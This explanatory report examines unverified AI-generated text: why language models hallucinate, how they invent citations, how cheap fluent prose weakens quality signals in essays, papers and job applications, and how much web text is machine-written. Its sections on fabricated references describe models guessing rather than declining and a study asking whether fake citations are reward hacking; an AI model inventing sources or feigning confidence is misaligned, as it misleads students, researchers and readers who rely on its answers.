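# Misinformation and unverified AI-generated text: effects on academic integrity and social trust

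## What is unverified AI-generated content, and what could it damage?

Unverified AI-generated content is text that a large language model has produced and that someone passes on before anyone has checked it. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Students put the output into essays, researchers put it into papers, and website owners fill pages with it. An LLM can produce a fluent page in seconds, but finding out whether the page is true, or who wrote it, still takes time, skill or money. That time, skill or money is the text's verification cost. Unverified content could damage the honesty of academic work and people's willingness to rely on one another and on institutions such as universities, science and the press.

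AI-generated text is unverified if nobody has checked whether it is accurate, so unverified text can still be correct. If a student pastes a chatbot's correct paragraph on photosynthesis into a lab report without reading it, the paragraph stays unverified until someone, such as a tutor, checks it against a textbook. The paragraph reads the same before and after the check, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether anyone has verified it.

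### How an LLM writes, and why it makes things up

An LLM starts from some text, usually a user's question, and calculates a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that could follow. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of writing. Nothing in that writing marks which statements are true, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. The model learns patterns, and its sentences come out true when those patterns match the truth, as with "the capital of France is". A date nearly always follows "she was born on", but the pattern does not determine which date. The model supplies one anyway, and if the date is wrong, the result is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false statement that an LLM presents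 as fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even when every statement it learns from is true, so cleaning up the training text would not eliminate them. Their argument uses the model as a true-or-false test, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The test is applied to a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If the model's probabilities broadly match the text it learned from, as pretraining aims to ensure, the model's error rate when writing will be at least roughly twice the rate at which the test sorts statements wrongly. Good and bad spelling are easy to sort, so models rarely misspell. Birthdays follow no rule, so the test fails on any birthday missing from the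 training text, and the model errs there too. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later stages of training reduce such errors, and a model can learn to answer "I don't know", so OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence largely to scoring. Most tests of LLMs give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that answers "I don't know". OpenAI reports that on one set of factual questions, its older o4-mini model answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model declined about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it ranks lower on accuracy despite giving far fewer wrong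 answers.

References to books and articles are unusually prone to this kind of error. Their form is rigid (surnames, year, title, journal, page numbers), so a program can reproduce it perfectly while getting every detail wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that sounded like something a researcher in that field might have written, but none was correct. All three also gave the wrong year, and two named the wrong university.

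An invented reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist, is usually assembled from pieces that each look right on their own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the typical pieces: real-sounding surnames from the right field, combined into a group that never published together; a respected journal or conference that never carried the title; and a title that nearly repeats a real one. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models without web search on passages with one reference missing. Every model invented some references, at rates from about 10% to 98%. Other references were only partly false, which arguably makes them harder to spot: they gave a real paper and its real first author, but added co-authors who had nothing to do with it.

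The statistics of pretraining do not fully explain why models fabricate citations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, which they say include references to publications. Later training may add to the problem. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared models straight from pretraining with models that had gone through the later stages, and asked both for answers with and without citations. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication only in the later-stage models. One reading is that training rewarded answers that look well sourced, because an evaluator who does not check citations cannot tell fake ones from real ones. Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", since a model that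 simply does as the user asks would behave in the same way. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) suggests that newer models may learn to cite while they have search tools, and then invent citations when the tools are off.

### One essay, three faults

A second-year student writing an essay on why some countries are richer than others might ask a chatbot for a section on the role of trust, paste in the answer and submit the essay under her name.

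The section opens correctly, with a fair summary of the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that no contract can foresee everything, so people who trust each other can make bargains that suspicious people have to forgo. *Trust and social capital*, by the economist Algan, sets out this argument at more length. The section then wrongly states that differences in trust are associated with four fifths of the variation in income per head between countries. Algan puts the share at one fifth, across 106 countries. The section ends with an invented reference, an article by two economists in a real journal, with volume and page numbers.

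Unverified AI-generated content could damage academic integrity. The International Center for Academic Integrity's *The Fundamental Values of Academic Integrity* (2021) defines academic integrity as a commitment to six values (honesty, trust, fairness, respect, responsibility and courage) and treats honesty as the foundation of the rest. Here, the term means honesty about who did a piece of academic work, how they did it and what it is based on.

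The correct passage doesn't mislead anyone about its subject, but she is dishonest about who wrote it when she presents it as her own. If her course had allowed chatbots and she had said she used one, the same words would have been unobjectionable. Her mark is also misleading, though less obviously. Alipasa and Ramirez point out in *Toward ethical and credible AI-assisted assessment* that assessment assumes a student's work reflects what the student knows, so the mark she earns for a correct paragraph about Arrow misrepresents her knowledge.

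The harm from the statistic is to truth. The figure is misinformation, which here means false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) also leaves intention out of the definition, because intention is hard to establish and is a fact about the person who spreads a claim, not about the claim. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread knowing it is false. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* instead limits "mis-information" to false content that people share without meaning harm, and treats "dis-information" as a separate category. The student did not know that her figure was wrong, so under either definition she spread misinformation, not disinformation. She could have made the same error without the chatbot by carelessly misreading Algan's chapter.

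The invented reference harms both. A writer who cites an article claims that it exists and supports the sentence, and implies having found and looked at it. Both claims are false here, even if the sentence itself is true. TEQSA's *Guidance note* (2024), from Australia's higher education regulator, lists fabricating information as a breach of academic integrity, alongside plagiarism and contract cheating. It is less clear whether she fabricated anything in the ordinary sense, since she did not know that the article didn't exist, though she did know that she had not read it.

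A tutor checking the section could search for the article's title in a minute or two, but a failed search would not quite prove that the article was invented, since Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that a real work may be missing from the indexes. Checking the statistic takes longer because the tutor has to find and read a reliable source. The facts in the correct passage are easy to check, but doing so does not show who wrote the passage.

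### Two routes to harm

Social trust is the belief that most people can be relied on. For decades, surveys have measured it with much the same question, whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. The OECD's *Understanding the Drivers of Trust in Government Institutions in Korea* traces this question to a version from 1957. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as universities, science or the press. Surveys usually measure it one institution at a time and focus heavily on government, with parliament, the police and the civil service as standard items. A tutor's trust in her own students is different from both. Algan describes separate survey questions about trust in people whom the respondent knows personally. The distinction is useful because relations in a seminar could sour badly without changing any national measure of social trust.

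The OECD distinguishes trust in an institution's competence, the expectation that it can do its job, from trust in its intentions, the expectation that it will act ethically and fairly. A university that graduates students who cannot tell one fifth from four fifths has a competence problem. If it knows that many essays are not the students' own work and certifies them anyway, people may start to doubt its intentions.

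Unverified text can do damage in two ways. First, people can believe false content. If another student finds the essay online and copies the four-fifths figure, the figure appears to have a second source. Second, people can come to doubt content that is true or honestly made. After the tutor discovers the invented reference, she no longer believes the passage on Arrow, although it is correct. She then wonders about the next essay as well, although the student wrote every word of it himself. The National Academies raise the possibility that misinformation undermines trust in important institutions, and the Council of Europe describes campaigns meant to sow mistrust and confusion, but suspicion like the tutor's can spread without a campaign.

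The two routes call for different remedies, which can work against each other. Nottingham Trent University's *Can you trust what you see online?* (2025) warns students that AI tools can generate fake academic articles that sound credible, and advises them to check who made something and why. This is sensible protection against believing falsehoods, but a reader who learns only that anything might be fake will believe fewer true articles as well as fewer false ones. Some loss of trust is healthy, such as doubt about an invented reference. It becomes damaging when readers can't tell what to doubt.

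None of these harms began with LLMs. The National Academies note that Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary defined misinformation as "false intelligence; false accounts". Researchers made up data and newspapers printed hoaxes long before chatbots existed. Essay mills, which write students' assignments for a fee, also predate chatbots, and TEQSA notes that Australian law prohibits anyone from providing or advertising such services. The regulator's definition of contract cheating, quoted in Western Sydney University's *Academic integrity*, covers students who outsource assessments to a third party, and lists commercial providers, current or former students, family members and acquaintances as suppliers. These suppliers have limited time, and many charge money. A chatbot can write the same essay for almost nothing, as often as anyone asks. It can also give an invented reference to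 someone who never meant to invent one. The question is therefore what happens to schools, research and public trust when plausible text becomes nearly free to produce in large quantities, but not to check.

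## Why does cheap text weaken the signs of quality that readers rely on?

A tutor with forty essays to mark, a referee with a stack of papers and someone reading about a medicine online don't look up every claim. They judge most of what they read by its fluency, length, technical terms and references. This is reasonable when checking takes a lot of work, and it worked tolerably well while those features took effort to produce, because someone who had bothered to write well had usually bothered about the content too. An LLM can now produce the same features without that effort, so they are weaker evidence that the content is good.

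Readers respond to such features even when they add no information. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people an LLM's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. People trusted answers with references more than answers without, and one reference raised trust as much as five. Some of the references were random web addresses left over from other people's questions. These earned less trust than relevant ones, but participants rarely checked. They hovered over a reference to see where it led in only 193 of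 the 1,976 answers with references, about one in ten. When they checked a random reference, they trusted the answer no more than one without references.

### Why effort made the signs informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) explained when a sign of quality can be informative. He considered employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and so rely on signals, which are things the applicant can choose to acquire, such as education. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to acquire. If it is equally hard for everyone, good and bad applicants will make the same choice about whether to acquire it.

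His example has two groups of applicants, whose work is worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the weaker group 1 and the stronger group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain bar and 1 to everyone else. If the bar is 1.5 units, reaching it costs a weaker applicant 1.5 and a stronger one 0.75. Because reaching it raises pay by only 1, only the stronger applicants do so. The employer finds that the educated applicants are better, although the education in this example has taught them nothing useful. Any bar between 1 and 2 units gives the same result.

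If a new tool cut both groups' costs to a tenth, the employer could restore the old sorting by raising the bar to somewhere between 10 and 20. If it cut both costs to zero, every applicant would clear every bar. Prose is closer to the second case. Writing still takes some effort, but a paragraph can only be so fluent, so readers can't demand ten times as much fluency. A student who understood the economics of trust could always write a clear page about it faster than one who had to learn the subject first, but with a chatbot both need about a minute.

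### The arithmetic of a polished text

Spence describes an employer who starts with probabilities based on applicants in general and updates them after seeing one applicant's signals. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Call a text "careful" if its writer checked the content. By the same rule, the probability that a polished text is careful is the share of all polished texts that are careful. The figures below are invented.

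| Situation, per 1,000 texts | Careful and polished | Careless and polished | Probability that a polished text is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes effort: 80% of 500 careful texts have it, and 20% of 500 careless ones | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Polish is cheap: 90% of 500 careful texts have it, and 80% of 500 careless ones | 450 | 400 | 53% |
| Polish is cheap and careless texts have multiplied: 90% of 250 careful texts have it, and 80% of 750 careless ones | 225 | 600 | 27% |

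Careless texts are much more polished in the second row than in the first, while careful texts are only slightly more polished. As a result, polish goes from being four times as common among careful texts as among careless ones to only about 1.1 times as common. The third row also adds a large number of careless texts. That increase alone would have lowered the probability that a polished text is careful from 80% to 57%. With both changes, the probability falls to 27%, close to the 25% that a reader would estimate without considering polish.

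How readers should use such a probability depends on how much effort checking takes. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, shows this with a theoretical model of scientific publishing, without data. Readers can ignore, trust or check each paper. Checking is better than ignoring if the expected benefit of a correct paper outweighs the effort of checking, and better than trusting if the expected harm from a wrong one outweighs that effort. Suppose that a wrong text does twice as much harm as a correct one does good and, for simplicity, that careful texts are correct and careless ones wrong. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a fifth of the benefit of a correct text, readers should check any text with a 20% to 90% probability of being correct. If it is equivalent to half the benefit, they should check only those between 50% and 75%. Above two thirds of the benefit, checking is never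 worthwhile, and readers should trust texts with a probability above 67% and ignore the rest.

A reader in that last position uses the polished texts in the first row of the table but rejects those in the second, including all 450 careful ones. So the change that lets careless text pass can also lead sensible readers to reject honest work. In Kuhle's model, readers also give up more by checking a paper as writing gets easier, even if nothing else changes, because they have a fixed amount of attention and a growing number of other papers to read.

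### Hidden quality, and where the used-car analogy fails

When readers can't tell careful writers from careless ones, careful writers may respond like the owners of good used cars in Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*. Owners know whether their car is good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars then prefer to keep them, which lowers both the average quality of the cars on offer and the price buyers will pay.

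In Akerlof's worked example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than the price will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its owner and three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

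The same incentive applies to text. Akerlof notes that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the one who supplied it. A student who spends three more hours on her sources slightly improves what her tutor expects of polished essays, but if the tutor cannot see the difference, the extra work does little for her own mark. Some careful students will stop doing it, which is one way the situation in the second row of the table can turn into the one in the third.

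Other parts of the analogy fit badly. In Akerlof's market, "only the seller knows" which cars are bad. The student with the wrong statistic and the invented reference did not know about either fault, so asking her to be honest about her essay's quality would not have helped much. A guarantee might have helped. Akerlof lists guarantees among the institutions that counteract hidden quality, because they move the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a writer who bears the risk has a reason to look for faults. Students also can't withdraw from the market as car owners can, because they have to submit something, so careful essays are still submitted but become harder to find.

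The biggest difference is that texts usually have names on them. Akerlof's other remedies include brand names and licences, and he counts university degrees among the certificates that buyers rely on. Spence limits his theory to people who appear in a market too rarely to build a reputation, which describes job seekers but not professors. Readers who lose faith in polish can fall back on who the author is, as Kuhle's model predicts. In his model, as writing costs approach zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks. Readers believe authors above a certain reputation without checking and ignore everybody else. Referees were already susceptible to names. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), cited by Kuhle, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only its Nobel laureate co-author's name, compared with 65% when they saw only the junior co-author's name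 and 48% when they saw no name.

### Evidence that the signs have weakened

For research papers, the main evidence comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives, covering January 2018 to June 2024. They identified LLM-assisted papers by comparing the wording of their abstracts with that of abstracts written before ChatGPT and of versions rewritten by an LLM. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

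More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The pattern held in all three archives, and also when the researchers used referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference as the outcome instead of publication. This is worse than the second row of the table, because complex writing had become a weak sign of lower quality within the LLM-assisted group.

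Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. This is plausible, but the study does not establish cause, and other explanations are possible. Referees who recognised LLM prose may have marked papers down for the style itself. Very elaborate wording may mainly indicate that an author pasted LLM text without editing it, since the detection method almost certainly misses authors who revise heavily. The data also predate today's much stronger models, and the reversal concerns the length of words and sentences, which does not directly measure clarity.

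The damage can grow even if referees become no more gullible. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models a journal whose reviewers are moderately impressed by good presentation. This does little harm while polish is hard to produce. If polish becomes easy enough, the same reviewers can turn a useful journal into a harmful one, because authors put effort into presentation at the expense of substance. In the model, this particular harm goes away if polish takes almost no effort, since it then no longer competes with substance for the author's effort.

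Job applications provide more detailed evidence because an online platform records what happens to each one. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* explains that cover letters used to show how good a candidate was and how much the candidate wanted the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Each application consists of a short written proposal and a price. The researchers had an LLM score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the job. They marked down proposals that a worker had copied almost unchanged from an earlier application.

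Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a clearly better one) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. From March 2024, it was worth about $15. This seems to be because scores no longer reflected effort. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application got higher scores, even though most took less than two minutes. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, those that took longer scored lower. Higher scores had also predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but they later stopped doing so. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this, but employers cannot see that time.

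Proposal scores were more spread out after ChatGPT than before, and employers could still have told good proposals from bad ones. But they could no longer learn much about a worker from the quality of the proposal.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so these figures describe what could happen if proposals became completely uninformative.

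Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing or in PHP, a programming language for websites, from the months around the launch of the same AI tool. After the launch, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which workers had used it. Experienced employers adjusted most. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with replies strengthened by 22%, much as Kuhle's model would suggest. Overall hiring and wages did not detectably change, though the data cover only about five months after the launch.

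### Was polish ever a fair test?

Many researchers will not miss fluent prose as a sign of quality. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) describes the burdens that English-language science has placed on people who grew up speaking another language: they spend more time writing, risk bias in peer review, and often pay a language editor. Spence's condition requires a signal to be easier for capable people to produce, but fluent English is also easier for native speakers, which makes it a less reliable sign of ability. In the first row of the table, 100 of the 500 careful texts are unpolished, and a reader who filters by polish loses all of them. If most of those 100 texts are by second-language writers, the filter has been sorting writers by their first language.

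Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted 36% to 60% more papers after they began using LLMs, depending on the archive. The increase was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This difference is what one would expect if having to write in English had slowed some researchers down, although names are a crude guide to first language and more papers are not necessarily better papers.

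Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. In Spence's example, if the two groups are equal in size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. If the higher wage requires 1.5 units of education, the weaker group gets 1, and the stronger group gets 2 but spends 0.75 on education, leaving 1.25. But the example leaves out the benefit of putting the right person in the right job, and journals and universities exist largely to make that kind of distinction.

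The objection is right about fluency but less convincing about signs of attention to the task. Galdin and Silbert scored the two separately and found that, before ChatGPT, employers paid more for proposals that engaged with their particular job, but not measurably more for general qualities such as clear English, a professional tone and mention of relevant skills. On that platform at least, the sign that LLMs damaged was not mainly a test of English.

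Whether second-language writers gain overall depends on what readers use instead to judge quality. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will turn to authors' pedigree and institutions, in which case outsiders would lose much of what they had gained from LLMs. Reputation may also be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could observe about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

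### Could checking become cheap too?

All of this assumes that writing gets easier and checking does not. But LLMs can also make checking easier by searching for a reference, recomputing a statistic or comparing a claim with its source. In Kuhle's model, if the attention needed to check a text falls by a larger proportion than the effort needed to write one, the trend reverses. Readers start checking established authors again and start reading unknown ones.

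Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes to rebuild peer review on this basis. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would judge whether the project was worthwhile, and AI systems would rerun the code and recalculate the statistics in the appendix. Reviewers would mostly disregard the quality of the prose, since it no longer shows how the research was done. Kostakos calls the paper a provocation. It offers no evidence that the scheme would work and doesn't settle who would verify the checks. Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, is more tentative. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), he says a next step is to find out whether LLMs can identify the more rigorous papers.

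Rerunning code is a stronger check than asking a chatbot whether a claim is true, because the result does not depend on how persuasive the author or the machine is. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) reports an experiment in which people were often confident in mistaken judgments. A reader who relies on a chatbot to check a claim is still judging text by its fluency.

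Errors that many texts share are harder still to catch. Kuhle considers an AI summary that reports the majority view of a large literature. Suppose that independent papers are right 80% of the time, and that the remaining papers repeat one AI system's answer. If that answer is wrong, most papers are still right as long as fewer than 37.5% of them repeat it. Above that share, the summary repeats the error to everyone who asks. Using several different systems would help only to a limited extent, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Kuhle cites, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

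Easier checking also helps readers judge whether a text is true much more than it helps them judge who wrote it. An LLM could have caught the problem with the student's four-fifths figure, but that would not have helped her tutor work out who wrote the paragraph on Arrow.

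## How much published text is machine-written, and is it less accurate?

Recent estimates of the share of web pages written by LLMs range from a tenth to more than a third. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different pages, and partly because they handled mistakes by AI detectors, which are programs that estimate whether an LLM wrote a text, in different ways. None of the estimates shows how much of this text is unverified, because detectors cannot measure whether anyone checked a page before publishing it.

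### New pages and all pages

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran text from new web pages through a commercial detector, Pangram v3. By mid-2025 it classed about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, the team aimed to sample 10,000 addresses newly saved by the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of websites, with no more than one from any site. They tested the longest paragraph on each page, provided it was in English and had at least 100 words. They chose Pangram because it did best of four detectors in their own tests, and they treated its labels as correct.

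In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 23.6% of web pages in August 2026, counting old pages as well as new ones, contained text that an LLM had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages, in every language, from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives much of the public web about once a month. The sample covers 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026 and excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Because the most heavily linked sites hold only a few per cent of all pages, the team sampled those sites more densely, then weighted the results to match the true proportions.

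Unlike Dolezal's figure, this one includes a correction for the detector's mistakes. A detector flags some human pages and misses some machine-written ones. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly marks. The detector will then flag *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all pages, and rearranging gives

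*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

On English pages, the team's main detector (a free version of Pangram) had a false positive rate of 4.5%, and it caught about 72% of the AI text in a standard test collection. Correcting for these error rates lowers small estimates and raises large ones. If the detector flagged 5% of pages, the true share would be under 1%, and if it flagged 30%, the true share would be about 38%.

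The researchers estimated the false positive rate from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published LLM text, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. The rate varied a lot. The detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The researchers estimated the catch rate from collections of texts whose authorship they already knew. Unlike the simpler formula, their full model lets the false positive rate depend on a page's language, length and kind of site, and allows both rates to shift once after 2021.

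That shift makes the estimate less certain. Flags may rise after 2021 because there is more AI text or because the detector has become worse at recognising human text, for example if people have started to write like chatbots, and the flags alone can't show which. Fifteen versions of the model that allowed one shift gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. "About one in four" is a sensible central estimate, but the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty.

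A third study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the gap between the first two. This Pew Research Center study also sampled Common Crawl, but only its English pages.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
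| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |

The two Pew figures come from the same crawl and the same detector, but one is more than three times the other because most of the web is old. This is the main reason a figure for new pages should be higher than one for all pages. Language has an effect in the same direction, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on only 17% of pages with no English. That is their least reliable figure, because the detector caught barely a third of the AI text in other languages. The two 35% figures match partly by chance, because they describe different samples a year apart, and only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's sample carry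 a date.

Two studies of English pages in Common Crawl, a month apart, estimated very different shares of AI-generated text, with Pew at 10% and Visokay and colleagues at 32.8%. To explain the gap, Visokay and colleagues point to the short pages they left out. They say the same detector would flag 13% to 19% if those pages were included, which is still above Pew's figure. The detector's settings may explain the rest. Pew's version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, against 4.5% for Visokay's, but a stricter setting also misses more AI text, and Pew did not correct for what it missed.

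All three studies rely on detectors from one company, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Visokay and colleagues added a second, unrelated detector, but it performed little better than chance on real web pages. Detector errors that matter little across millions of pages can also make the verdict on a single essay wrong.

### Where the machine-written text is

People who mostly read large, established sites will encounter a smaller share of AI text than the headline figure. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor, but on 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. It has risen in every group, but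 the two least connected groups account for about four fifths of the growth since 2021. Overall growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then.

Newspapers seem nearer the low end. Russell and colleagues (2026), whom Visokay and colleagues cite, examined 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 and detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

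Web crawls mostly miss social media. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 51 large Reddit communities for machine-written comments from 2022 to 2024. These were rare overall, but their share peaked at around 8% or 9% in a few communities in particular months. The team counted only long comments that a detector rated almost certain to be machine-written, so the real share was probably higher. The data are now two years old.

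### Has the web become less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues surveyed American adults, most of whom believed they were seeing more false information as AI text spread. The researchers devised ways to test this complaint and five other common ones, measuring whether each problem got worse in the months when the detector found more AI text.

The researchers found that web pages had become more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. They measured meaning with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. On this scale, AI pages were a third more similar to one another than human pages were (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 would mean identical). Their average score for positive tone was about double, at 0.70 against 0.34. The researchers worry that the range of ideas online is narrowing. It may be, but the comparison doesn't control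 for subject matter. AI text clusters on commercial sites, which were full of upbeat copy about similar products long before ChatGPT.

The evidence did not support the other four complaints, including the one about factual accuracy. The correlation between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors was −0.19, a very slight tendency towards fewer errors that could easily be due to chance. This contradicted what the public believed and surprised the researchers.

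In the test, an older LLM, GPT-4o-mini, picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty paid annotators then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, or having conflicting or insufficient evidence. The error rate was the share of claims they marked as refuted.

The sample was small. Each annotator handled five pages, for a total of roughly 250 according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Over 33 months, that is seven or eight pages and at most about 38 claims a month. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of claims on human pages and 10% on AI pages are false. As AI pages went from none to 35% of the total, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 3.5 points in either direction, so the test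 would probably miss this rise even though AI pages had twice the error rate of human ones.

The study would probably have detected a very large increase in false claims. If half of all claims on AI pages had been false, the overall error rate would have passed 20%. The result is therefore decent evidence that plain falsehoods had not overrun the web by mid-2025, but much weaker evidence that accuracy held steady. Human-written pages also contain errors, and a chatbot's summary may be no less accurate than the hurried marketing copy it replaced.

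Even a large version of this test would miss some kinds of error. According to The Decoder, Dolezal told the news site 404 Media that AI could be adding claims that nobody can check, and these never count as refuted. Subtle errors could be missed in the same way, because an annotator who searched for a minute or two might well have marked the student's four-fifths figure "not enough evidence". The study also tells us little about scholarly papers, where invented references are a separate problem.

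### How often models err when someone asks them directly

A model's own error rate matters more when people ask a chatbot directly than when they read a web page. An editor may have corrected the page, but no one edits the chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

*AA-Omniscience*, from the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests each model on 6,000 questions from six fields. An LLM wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Unlike most such tests, it deducts marks for wrong answers in its main score. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

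Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). It later reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, among those it didn't get right. If a model with a rate of 59% got 60% of the questions right (an invented figure), it would have given wrong answers to 59% of the other 40%, or about 24% of all questions. With a rate of 4%, it would have been wrong on fewer than 2%. A low rate isn't proof of knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, and the highest accuracy, 67%, for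 Claude Fable 5.1. The questions are evidently hard, so everyday use should produce fewer errors. The gap between 4% and 59% among leading models suggests that guessing now depends a good deal on how developers train them.

Voting rules are closer to what ordinary people ask about, and the right answers are on official websites. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the project had collected 151,872 answers in total about 63 closely fought races. McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, about 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date.

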